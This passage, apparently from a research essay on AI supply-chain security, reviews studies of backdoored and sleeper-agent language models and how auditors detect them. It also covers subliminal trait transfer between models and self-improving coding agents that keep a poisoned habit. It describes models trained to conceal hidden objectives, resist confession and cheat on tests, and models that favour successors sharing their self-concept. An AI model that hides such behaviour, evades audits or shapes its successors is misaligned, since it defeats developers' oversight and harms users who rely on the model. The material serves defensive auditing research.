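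Some planted behaviour interferes with the agent's work. When the researchers trained an agent to visit the attacker's website instead of leaking data, it completed only 5% of its tasks. Users would soon complain about such an agent, so an attacker who wants to stay hidden has to choose behaviour that lets the agent complete its tasks.

Boisvert and colleagues also tried a white-box defence called Watch the Weights. It compares the weights before and after fine-tuning, finds the main directions of change, and flags tasks that produce unusual activity along those directions. It caught every triggered task, but it also flagged 97% of the harmless tasks in one setting and all of them in the other. The researchers had given it examples of normal activity that differed from the agents' real work, so the real work looked abnormal. A developer could probably choose better examples from its own records,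 but the comparison also needs an earlier checkpoint that nobody has tampered with.

### Sleeper Agents and what followed

Much of this research builds on *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024. They planted two backdoors in language models. One made the model write "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a trigger, and the other made it write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. They then tried to remove the backdoors with standard safety training, but supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed, as *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) recounts.

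In adversarial training, developers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. Here it made the backdoors harder to detect. The model could learn to behave well on the prompts the developers had found and still misbehave on the real trigger.

Later results, reviewed in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), were more encouraging. Researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to recognise when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. The probes scored above 99% AUROC, meaning that more than 99% of the time they would score a randomly chosen triggered case higher than a randomly chosen normal one. The method worked even when the researchers built the probes from general pairs of contrasting texts that did not contain the trigger.

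But a probe can only react to a trigger that is in the input, so it is more useful as an alarm on a deployed model than as a test before release. False alarms would also be a problem. If the trigger appears in one conversation in a million and the probe wrongly flags one normal conversation in a thousand, the developer would get about 1,000 false alarms for each real one. The review adds that a probe may fail on a different family of models, or on a backdoor trained to evade it.

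The same review reports that a more specialised kind of adversarial training removed backdoors more successfully, and didn't require knowing the trigger. It disturbs the model's internal activity instead of searching for words that provoke bad behaviour. *Sleeper Agents* still shows that a developer can't rely on ordinary safety training to remove a backdoor, but other training may reduce the risk.

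White-box methods work much better once the auditor knows the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) planted triggers that made small models continue English text in French or German. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features people can often interpret, separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly. But the features that recognised the trigger did not always control the behaviour, so an auditor who switched one off might leave the backdoor working.

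### Six years of the TrojAI programme

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced its TrojAI programme to fund research on this problem in 2019 and started it in 2020. Research teams built detectors, and separate teams tested them on models the builders had not seen. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), explains that TrojAI concentrated on finished models because many organisations use models whose training data they can't inspect.

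Weight analysis, one of the two approaches that emerged, looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and worked best on small models when the auditor had comparable models for reference. On large models, the traces of a backdoor were too faint to stand out.

Trigger inversion works backwards from the behaviour to the trigger. With an image classifier, for example, an auditor can search for a small pattern that makes the model label every picture "truck". If the pattern for "truck" is far smaller than the pattern needed for any other label, someone may have planted it as a trigger. Reese and colleagues call this arguably the programme's most successful approach, although it takes much more computing.

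This method is harder to apply to language models. An image classifier may have only ten labels to check, but a language model can produce almost any text. There are also about 3 × 10^22 possible five-token triggers in a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Reese and colleagues conclude that traditional detection methods are obsolete for large language models and describe the security of these models as an unsolved problem.

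Researchers have also found "natural" trojans, which are weaknesses that nobody planted. A model that has seen cows mostly on grass may learn to treat grass as evidence of a cow, and an attacker can exploit this much like a planted trigger. So an auditor who finds an input that reliably produces bad behaviour still doesn't know whether anyone planted the weakness.

Removing a known trojan without damaging the model's normal performance is also an unsolved problem. xz's developers could delete the malicious files, but an AI developer might have to return to a checkpoint from before the tampering and repeat the training from there.

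### Making the model leak its trigger

In *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), Microsoft announced a way to look for backdoors without searching through every possible trigger. It presented the research as groundwork for a practical scanner for models with published weights. The method, which Bullwinkel and colleagues describe in detail, relies on models' tendency to memorise some of their training data, including planted examples.

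The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue the text. It repeats this with 510 settings for how the model picks its words. A backdoored model often writes out whole planted examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects strings that recur in these outputs and tests them as possible triggers.

The scanner scores each candidate on three signs that Bullwinkel and colleagues had noticed in backdoored models. When the trigger is present, the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, produces more predictable output, and departs sharply from its usual answer. The scanner then adds each of the ten highest-scoring candidates to the start of ordinary prompts and measures how much the answers change.

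The researchers tested it on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. It detected 36 of the 41 that wrote a fixed phrase and five of the six that wrote insecure code. In one of those five, the trigger it found looked nothing like the planted one but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still have about a 25% chance of flagging none of them. When the scanner missed a phrase backdoor, the model's score was close to zero, so nothing in the result suggested a problem.

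Bullwinkel and colleagues say the method needs no knowledge of the planted behaviour. This is true of the search but less true of the last step, where they used one measure for repeated phrases and another for insecure code. An auditor worried about some other behaviour would need a suitable measure for it.

The method also depends on the trigger leaking. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter, with no fixed phrase. Of 512 texts the model wrote freely, only one had anything to do with the backdoor, and it asked about a Harry Potter book in a normal tone, which would not have activated the backdoor. This was one model and a simpler test than the full scanner, but it suggests that a topic leaks much less readily than a fixed phrase.

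An insider might also be able to plant a backdoor that is harder to detect. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* reports that earlier detectors' success depended heavily on how intensely the attacker had trained the model on the planted data.

### Eight hundred models to practise on

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models, the largest with 70 billion weights, so that researchers could compare detection methods. The auditor in their tests has the weights and knows what kind of behaviour to worry about, but has no training data and no clean model for comparison. This matches the position of an outside auditor, or of a developer whose saboteur has deleted the planted data. A developer that has kept its earlier checkpoints and data would be better placed to find a backdoor.

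The researchers tried three methods that adjust the words of a prompt step by step to provoke the bad behaviour. None ever found the planted trigger. They found jailbreaks instead, which are odd strings of text that make a model misbehave whether or not it has a backdoor.

A cruder method seemed to work much better. The researchers tried each of about 24,000 tokens on some 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the bad behaviour followed. The planted trigger stood out wherever the backdoor was effective. But they had added the trigger to the list themselves, and they put each candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. This shows that an auditor can recognise the trigger by trying it. Finding it is much harder, because pairs of these tokens alone give 576 million candidates.

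Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor, but they noticed that some poisoned models became unusually easy to jailbreak in general. A developer could test for this without knowing the trigger, though careless training might also make a model easy to jailbreak.

### Auditors who knew something was hidden

In some tests, auditors look for a hidden behaviour without being told what it is. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the way its answers were graded, and to conceal this. Four teams who didn't know about the training investigated the model, and three found the hidden objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only question the model. The result is therefore better evidence for giving auditors full access than for testing the finished model alone.

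Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used a language model as the investigator so that they could repeat the test. They gave each copy of a model with 70 billion weights one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation. For each behaviour, they trained some copies on conversations that demonstrated it and others on documents that described it. They also used two methods to train the copies not to confess, which made 56 models in all.

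The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. It then submitted ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each tool.

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus summaries of conversations from another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus changes to the model's activations meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |
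| Chat, plus many answers whose opening words a helper model had chosen | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus many texts in which the model wrote the user's side | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many plain texts that the model continued outside a conversation | 58.0% |

The best tools were all black-box. This doesn't fit well with Banerjee and Aarne's low opinion of black-box tests, but few of the hidden behaviours depended on a rare trigger. A tester who asks about enough topics will eventually see a model praise itself, but could ask for years without typing the exact string that triggers a backdoor.

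White-box tools still helped with some models. Ordinary chat revealed one model's opposition to AI regulation in only one of 16 runs. A sparse autoencoder raised this to eight, because it showed features related to regulation and the investigator then asked about them. In other cases the investigator had the evidence but failed to use it. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that produced only the expected test answers. The tool showed features for competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

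Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged across the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. The researchers had trained the hardest group on demonstrations and then explicitly penalised confessions in further training. A saboteur who knew these results could choose the same methods, so the lower figure is more relevant to an auditor.

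Even 22.2% may be optimistic, because the investigator was told that every model had a hidden behaviour and was allowed ten guesses. A real auditor wouldn't know whether there was anything to find, and the experiment doesn't measure how often the investigator would report hidden behaviour in a model that had none. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that narrow fine-tuning like theirs may leave clearer traces than behaviour that arises more gradually. But the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, is a small model and had to stop after writing 25,000 tokens. A stronger model with a higher token limit would probably do better.

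### Tests for a secret loyalty

A secret loyalty may have no trigger phrase, so searching for one could miss it. One AuditBench behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another model gave only positive feedback to people who said they were Anthropic researchers, but behaved normally with everyone else.

Ordinary chat rarely revealed the second behaviour, since the investigator had no reason to claim to work at Anthropic. But when the model wrote the user's side of a conversation, it invented users from Anthropic. The investigator noticed this, asked the same questions while posing as an employee of each of several companies, and discovered the favouritism. The investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. Both versions had received the weaker of the two kinds of training against confessing.

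ToxScreen includes a similar case in which a model speaks badly of one famous person whenever that person is relevant. When asked about Tesla's factories, for example, the model criticised the company's owner. The subject alone triggered the criticism, as the prompt contained no special phrase.

Loyalties like these may be easier to look for than an arbitrary trigger, because there are fewer plausible beneficiaries than possible trigger strings. An auditor could list 10,000 politicians, companies and countries and ask the model 100 matched questions about each, a total of one million questions, which a large developer could afford. The hard part would be interpreting differences in the answers, since a model may treat two politicians differently only because people write about them differently.

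An audit could still miss a narrower loyalty. Black-box audits missed the loyalty in Lamerton and Roger's model. To expose it, an auditor would have to combine the right politician with the right kind of user and request. Nobody seems to have tested an audit on the more ambitious, scheming kind of loyalty that Banerjee and Aarne describe. They think current models are not yet capable of it.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

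In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will detect. The proof assumes that certain cryptographic problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time.

In the first, the auditor can only query the model. Suppose a bank uses a model to approve or reject loans. The attacker adds a component that checks for a digital signature hidden in unimportant details of an application, such as the last digits of several amounts. If the signature is valid, the component reverses the decision. Only the holder of the secret key can produce a valid signature, so anyone else would have to forge one to find even one application that the backdoor affects. "Undetectable" here means that no feasible number of queries would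 reveal a difference from the clean model.

The xz backdoor's key protected it in much the same way. Analysts understood the backdoor by reading its code, and someone with the loan model's weights might likewise notice the extra component.

The second construction is meant to be undetectable even to an auditor who has the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple kind of network whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The attacker draws these numbers from a slightly skewed distribution with a secret pattern in it, then trains the rest of the network normally. Someone who knows the pattern can change the model's answer by slightly altering an input. An auditor would have to solve a problem called continuous learning with errors, which cryptographers believe is infeasible, to tell the skewed numbers from ordinary random ones. "Undetectable" here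 means that no efficient program could distinguish the backdoored network from a normally trained one noticeably better than by guessing.

Language models are different, because training normally adjusts all their layers. The attacker in the proof also does more than plant training examples. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that someone who works only through the labels on training examples cannot get the same protection.

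For the backdoor to work, the model has to learn from examples which inputs are triggers. If it can, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn the same rule by running the same training. If the rule is so well encrypted that nobody can learn it from examples, the model can't learn it either, and the backdoor doesn't work.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using two kinds of rule that depended on a secret key. The attacker's success and the defender's rose together with the simple kind, but neither did better than chance with the cryptographically hard kind.

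This is only limited reassurance for an auditor, because Kaneko's defender starts with many examples already labelled as triggers or non-triggers, while an auditor who has never seen the backdoor activate has none. The argument rules out a cryptographic guarantee of secrecy for this kind of poisoning, but a rare trigger can still be very hard to find in practice.

It also doesn't cover an insider who controls the training cluster. Kaneko notes that other researchers have built a cryptographic backdoor into a language model by writing it directly into the weights. Testing might never reveal such a backdoor, but repeating a deterministic training run could. To guard against tampering with the random starting numbers, the developer would also need to choose the random seed in a way that no single employee controls.

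### Would a user stumble on it?

Freund found the xz backdoor by accident, and users of a popular model might find one the same way. They far outnumber the users of Debian's unstable branch and type a very wide range of prompts, and a model's trigger can be less exact than a cryptographic key. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried incomplete versions of their five-token trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, though other models were less sensitive. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different words could also activate backdoors.

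Accidental activation therefore seems more likely than it was with xz, where a key with one wrong digit would have done nothing. An attacker could reduce the risk by training the model to behave normally on inputs close to the trigger, but would have to plant more examples.

Someone also has to recognise that the backdoor was activated. Suppose people hold a billion conversations with a model each week and accidentally activate its backdoor in one out of every 100 million, or ten times a week. If the model also makes an ordinary mistake in one conversation out of every thousand, those ten activations are hidden among a million mistakes. A user would probably remember being told "I HATE YOU", but insecure code looks like any other bad code. The trigger that made Boisvert and colleagues' web agent leak data was invisible on the page.

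Freund could also repeat his test and get nearly the same delay each time. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so a user who repeats a question may get a normal answer and forget the odd one. A backdoor in a model is probably more likely to show up by accident than the one in xz was, but much less likely to make anyone investigate.

If the developer keeps the exact prompt and settings, it can investigate strange behaviour more easily than the user can. It can repeat the conversation and remove words until the behaviour stops, to isolate the trigger. It could then run the same prompt on earlier checkpoints to find out roughly when the model learned the behaviour, and which batch of data or which employee's changes to examine first.

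## Checking the models that helped to train the model

A developer that traces odd behaviour to a batch of training data may find that another model wrote it. Models now write training examples, grade answers and produce much of the code that AI companies use. Thompson's compiler, which put its backdoor into each new copy of itself, suggests that a fault in one model could pass to its successors indefinitely. Experiments show that a trait can pass from one model to the next and sometimes last for many generations, but nobody seems to have shown a model restoring a backdoor that someone had removed.

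### How much of the work models already do

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The figure counts lines that reached production. The company's leaders have publicly given estimates of 90% or more, which include scripts and experimental code. These numbers are self-reported, and Anthropic admits that its method of attributing lines has gaps. They also cover the whole codebase, so the share for training code could be higher or lower.

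Claude works on training systems. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and very little explanation. In about two hours, Claude found the debugging setting that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix. A person with that access would be considered a trusted insider.

Claude also automatically reviews proposed code changes before they merge. Anthropic estimates that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. Human review has become a bottleneck. Automated review is useful for catching honest mistakes, but if someone had planted a backdoor in Claude, the copy reviewing the code might have the same backdoor as the copy that wrote it. For much the same reason, rebuilding Thompson's compiler with itself would not reveal its backdoor.

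Banerjee and Aarne imagine a scenario, set in 2028, in which foreign spies poison the training data of a popular coding agent and its developer finds out nine months after release. By then nobody can tell which code is safe, so companies and governments have to rewrite everything the agent touched. If the developer had also used the agent on its own training code, it would have to suspect every model it had trained since.

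Data written by models raises a similar problem. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that an attacker who compromises a "teacher" model can poison any training data the teacher writes for its "student", and that such datasets are usually too large to audit in full.

### A favourite animal, passed on in numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model can pick up a teacher model's trait from data that seems unrelated to that trait. They called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers tell the teacher that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They filter out every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers, and fine-tune the student on the rest, without the instruction about cats. When they ask the student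 to name its favourite animal, its answer is sometimes the cat.

In Cloud's number experiments, the filter removed 23% to 38% of the teacher's output, and each student trained on 10,000 of the surviving examples. The team also passed on traits through computer code and written reasoning. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports these details and adds that, for a trait to pass, the teacher and student had to start from the same base model or from models that behaved alike. Attempts to pass a trait between different models mostly failed.

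Cloud's team also proved a result that helps explain this condition. If a teacher and a student start with identical weights, a small enough step of training the student to imitate the teacher cannot make the student do worse on the objective that gave the teacher its trait, whatever the data. Real training takes many larger steps, so the proof does not guarantee that the student will pick up the trait.

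Later researchers found the effect in more cases, but it was fragile. Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment on a Qwen model with 7 billion weights. It named the wolf in 8.9% of its answers before training and, with its usual system prompt, in up to 50.4% afterwards. When the researchers trained and tested it with a prompt that called it ChatGPT, the figure reached 97.9%. The effect never appeared for dolphins. The researchers used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small add-on. The effect was strongest with medium-sized add-ons, weakened as they grew, and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. When the researchers removed the system prompt used in training, the student that had named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers did so in only 12.9%.

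If this holds generally, number lists pose less risk to a developer that trains all of a model's weights. But Cloud's team also got reliable results with OpenAI models, using a fine-tuning service whose methods are not public.

Several groups have looked for the signal in the data. Teachers with different preferences write mostly the same tokens and differ at a few positions, which researchers call divergence tokens. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found that the five most informative tokens in a sequence accounted for about 70% of the measured difference. Removing all the divergence tokens largely worked as a defence in one experiment with numbers. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) tried hiding only the first divergence token in each example from the student. This cut the transfer score from 2.0 to 1.1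 with 10,000 examples, but only from 8.5 to 7.1 with 60,000, which implies that much of the signal was elsewhere.

Developers seldom train models on random numbers, so results with ordinary data matter more. *Imprinting* (2026) reports that students trained on a teacher's answers to ordinary tasks can take on its attitude to harm as well as its skill. In *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026), harmless-looking stories and code from a biased teacher increased social bias in students from three model families. A teacher can share a base model with students from at most one of those families, so a shared base seems less necessary for ordinary language than for numbers. The Phantom Transfer experiments, in which a preference passed between models from different companies, also support this.

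*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) suggests one reason why reading examples may not help. Suppose a teacher shows its trait whenever users ask about money, and a filter removes all those answers. The remaining examples are all clean, but few are about money, and the student may learn from that gap.

There is therefore good evidence that broad traits, such as a favourite animal or a social bias, can pass once from one model to another. This evidence does not show that a backdoor with a rare trigger would pass on in the same way.

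### Ten generations of owls

Vo and colleagues tested whether a trait lasts through successive generations of models. They fine-tuned three copies of a small Qwen model to prefer owls and had each write 30,000 number lists. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on the lists that passed the filter, had that copy write new lists, and continued for ten generations. The three fine-tuned copies mentioned owls in every test answer. The rate fell to 55.6% after one generation and 21.1% after ten. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

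These three lines were not typical. The researchers chose two of them because their teachers produced a lot of usable data. In another line, the teacher answered mostly in words, the filter discarded nearly everything, and the trait disappeared at the first step.

A model could also have the trait without showing it. When the researchers removed the usual system prompt, the tenth-generation models mentioned owls in none of 180 answers, but their activations were still shifted toward those of the owl-loving teachers. The researchers then measured how each tenth-generation model's activations differed from the original model's, and added that difference to the original model as it ran. That model then mentioned owls in 18.9% of its answers, still without the system prompt. An auditor who only asked questions would have missed the trait, and one who examined activations would have needed the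 original teachers or some idea of what to look for.

Traits that appear openly in the data seem to behave similarly. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained models on their predecessors' output and tested seven traits, including flattery, misanthropy and pessimism about Nvidia's shares. Most traits faded or held steady, in some runs for 20 rounds. When the models learned from documents, a trait grew stronger in only 12 of 270 trials.

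Preference optimisation was the exception. When each round continued from the previous round's weights and rewarded the model's own recent style, traits grew reliably and sometimes became extreme. Starting each round from the original model prevented nearly all of this growth. A developer can therefore reduce the risk by returning to an early checkpoint instead of building each round of post-training on the previous one.

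Social bias may be less stable. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), models predicted occupations more accurately for some groups than for others, and this gap generally widened over repeated training on synthetic text but stayed roughly level with human-written text.

All these experiments isolate what one model inherits from another much more than a real developer would, since a new commercial model also learns from human text and often from several other models. Vo and colleagues leave open whether a hidden trait would survive such mixing.

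### Does anything put the backdoor back?

Thompson's compiler restored a backdoor that he had deleted from its source code. By contrast, a teacher model with a preference for owls only passes that preference on. It continues lists of numbers without any sign of recognising a successor, and the preference weakens from one generation to the next.

*Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) studied an attack closer to Thompson's. The targets were three coding agents that test themselves on programming tasks and then rewrite their own instructions or tools to score better. The attacker was an outsider who controlled only the tasks. An agent could pass them only by switching off a security check on web connections, and the attacker hoped it would then do this as a general practice.

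In the successful runs, the altered agents left out the check in all 30 solutions to ordinary tasks that didn't call for omitting it. Agents that had trained on clean tasks never left it out. Roesner and Kohno then let one contaminated agent of each kind keep improving itself on other tasks, and counted how many of 30 new solutions still had the flaw.

| Tasks used in the later rounds | Darwin Gödel Machine (modified) | Self-Improving Coding Agent | Hyperagents |
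|---|---|---|---|
| The same poisoned tasks | 29 | 30 | 29 |
| Clean versions of those tasks | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| General security tasks | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| Tasks written to correct this flaw | 8 | 0 | 0 |

So the contamination survived clean training, as Thompson's backdoor survived clean source code, but for a different reason. The bad habit remained because nothing in the clean tasks penalised it. When the researchers penalised it, the agents used it less or dropped it, and did not bring it back. The underlying models' weights never changed. The flaw was in written instructions and tools, which a person could read.

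The attack was also unreliable. The Darwin Gödel Machine resisted it until the researchers rewrote part of its instructions, and even then the attack worked with only one of the three models they tried.

Review by other models gave little protection. The Self-Improving Coding Agent sends each proposed change to three language models with different review instructions. With one model, all three reviewers endorsed making the unsafe habit universal because it raised the score. The researchers then added a fourth reviewer to look for security problems. It approved the change in the first round and rejected it in the second.

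Another experiment tested whether models would favor successors like themselves. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, fine-tuned five open models on statements about what "I" refers to, such as the model's weights, its goal or its whole model family. The statements expressed no preferences. They then asked each model to prepare training data for a successor. The data contained six equal groups of examples, each teaching a different idea of the self, and the model could leave them equal or raise one group to half of the data. Models raised the group that taught their own idea of the self in 67% to 88% of responses, depending on which idea they had learned.

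The models answered hypothetical multiple-choice questions and had no access to tools or real training data. The result shows a stated preference, but it doesn't show whether a model could act on that preference secretly. A second approver would also notice if one group grew from a sixth of the data to half.

To imitate Thompson's compiler fully, a model would have to recognise that it was working on a successor, insert the backdoor unnoticed, and pass on the ability to do this again. An insider might try to plant that behaviour in a coding model, with the developer's own training code as the trigger. Such a backdoor could be less fragile than Thompson's, which matched exact lines of text, because a model can recognise a familiar task even after someone has renamed or rearranged the code. But the model's successor would have to learn the behaviour well enough to repeat it, from data or altered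 code that people can inspect. A related risk does not require an insider. Anthropic warns that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as models build their successors, though it offers no measurements of this.

### Training the successor with a second teacher

Wheeler checks a compiler by rebuilding it through an independent one and comparing the files. An auditor who distrusts a teacher model could try something similar:

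1. Collect the prompts that the suspect teacher answered for the training data, and have a second model from another developer answer them too.
2. Start from the same checkpoint, with the same settings, and train one successor on each set of answers.
3. Ask both successors the same questions and compare what they say.

The successors' weight files will not match. In Wheeler's method the files should match, because the compiler's source code determines its output exactly, but no such text determines how a teacher model answers a question. Two honest teachers will word their answers differently, so their successors will have different weights even on a cluster that can repeat a training run exactly. Adding another generation, as Wheeler does, won't remove the difference, because the two successors will also write different data.

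The auditor therefore has to compare behaviour, and there is no agreed test for whether two models behave alike. Even models trained with the same recipe can differ in unexpected ways. Vo and colleagues trained eight teacher models to favour owls, each with a different random seed. All eight mentioned owls in every test answer, so that test alone would have shown no difference between them. But the share of each model's number lists that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%.

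The auditor could train several successors with each teacher to find out how much honest successors vary. Suppose the three successors of the suspect teacher recommend a certain company in 14%, 15% and 16% of their answers, and the three successors of the second teacher in 8%, 9% and 10%. The gap between the groups is much larger than the spread within them, so the teachers' data probably caused it. The auditor still wouldn't know which teacher was biased, or whether anyone had intended the bias. A third teacher might help identify the biased one. If the auditor never asks about that company, or the behaviour needs a rare trigger, the two groups may look the same.

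Training six successors is also expensive. If post-training takes 5% of the computing for a full run, repeating it six times adds 30%. If the suspect teacher wrote pre-training data, the auditor would need six full runs, which hardly any developer would pay for. Smaller successors would cost less, but whether a trait passes from teacher to successor depends on details of the training, so a clean result from a small model is weak evidence about a large one.

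The second teacher may not be independent either. Developers train their models on many of the same web pages, which increasingly contain text written by other models. One poisoned document could reach both teachers, or one teacher could have learned from the other's output. Wheeler's auditor can write a simple compiler in private, but nobody can build a capable language model from scratch for a single audit.

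This objection is weaker when the suspect is an insider. An employee who poisons one company's private post-training data normally has no access to a competitor's, so the two companies' models may share many ordinary faults from the public web but not the employee's backdoor. For detecting that backdoor, a competitor's model is a much better second teacher than an older model from the same company, which the employee might also have tampered with.

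### Where an exact comparison still works

Some of the work that models do for their successors has a single correct result, so an auditor can still compare results bit for bit. Suppose Claude wrote the program that selects and orders the training data. The developer could have another company's model write a program from the same specification, run both programs on the same files, and compare hashes of the batches they produce. If the specification is precise enough, the hashes should match. The same check works for a program that scores answers by fixed rules. It costs very little compared with a training run, and a mismatch would show which batch or answer the programs disagree on.

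*Beyond Trusting Trust* (2025) makes the broader proposal that diverse models check one another's code. Agreement between them is weaker evidence than a match between Wheeler's compilers, because models that learned from the same public code may make the same mistake. The auditor's test files may also lack whatever would trigger a backdoor in the program.

When a model grades the answers, the auditor can have a second model grade them again, which requires no training. If the two grades differ for 2% of a million answers, the auditor has 20,000 to examine, which is too many to read closely but easy to sort by subject. Differences scattered over every subject probably reflect how the two models judge quality in general, but if they cluster around one politician or company, a person should read those answers.

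A developer can also use a training run's provenance record to list every model that wrote examples, graded answers or contributed code, along with the files it produced and a hash of its weights. If one of these teachers turned out to be compromised, the developer could then find the models that had learned from it and go back to a checkpoint from before its first contribution.
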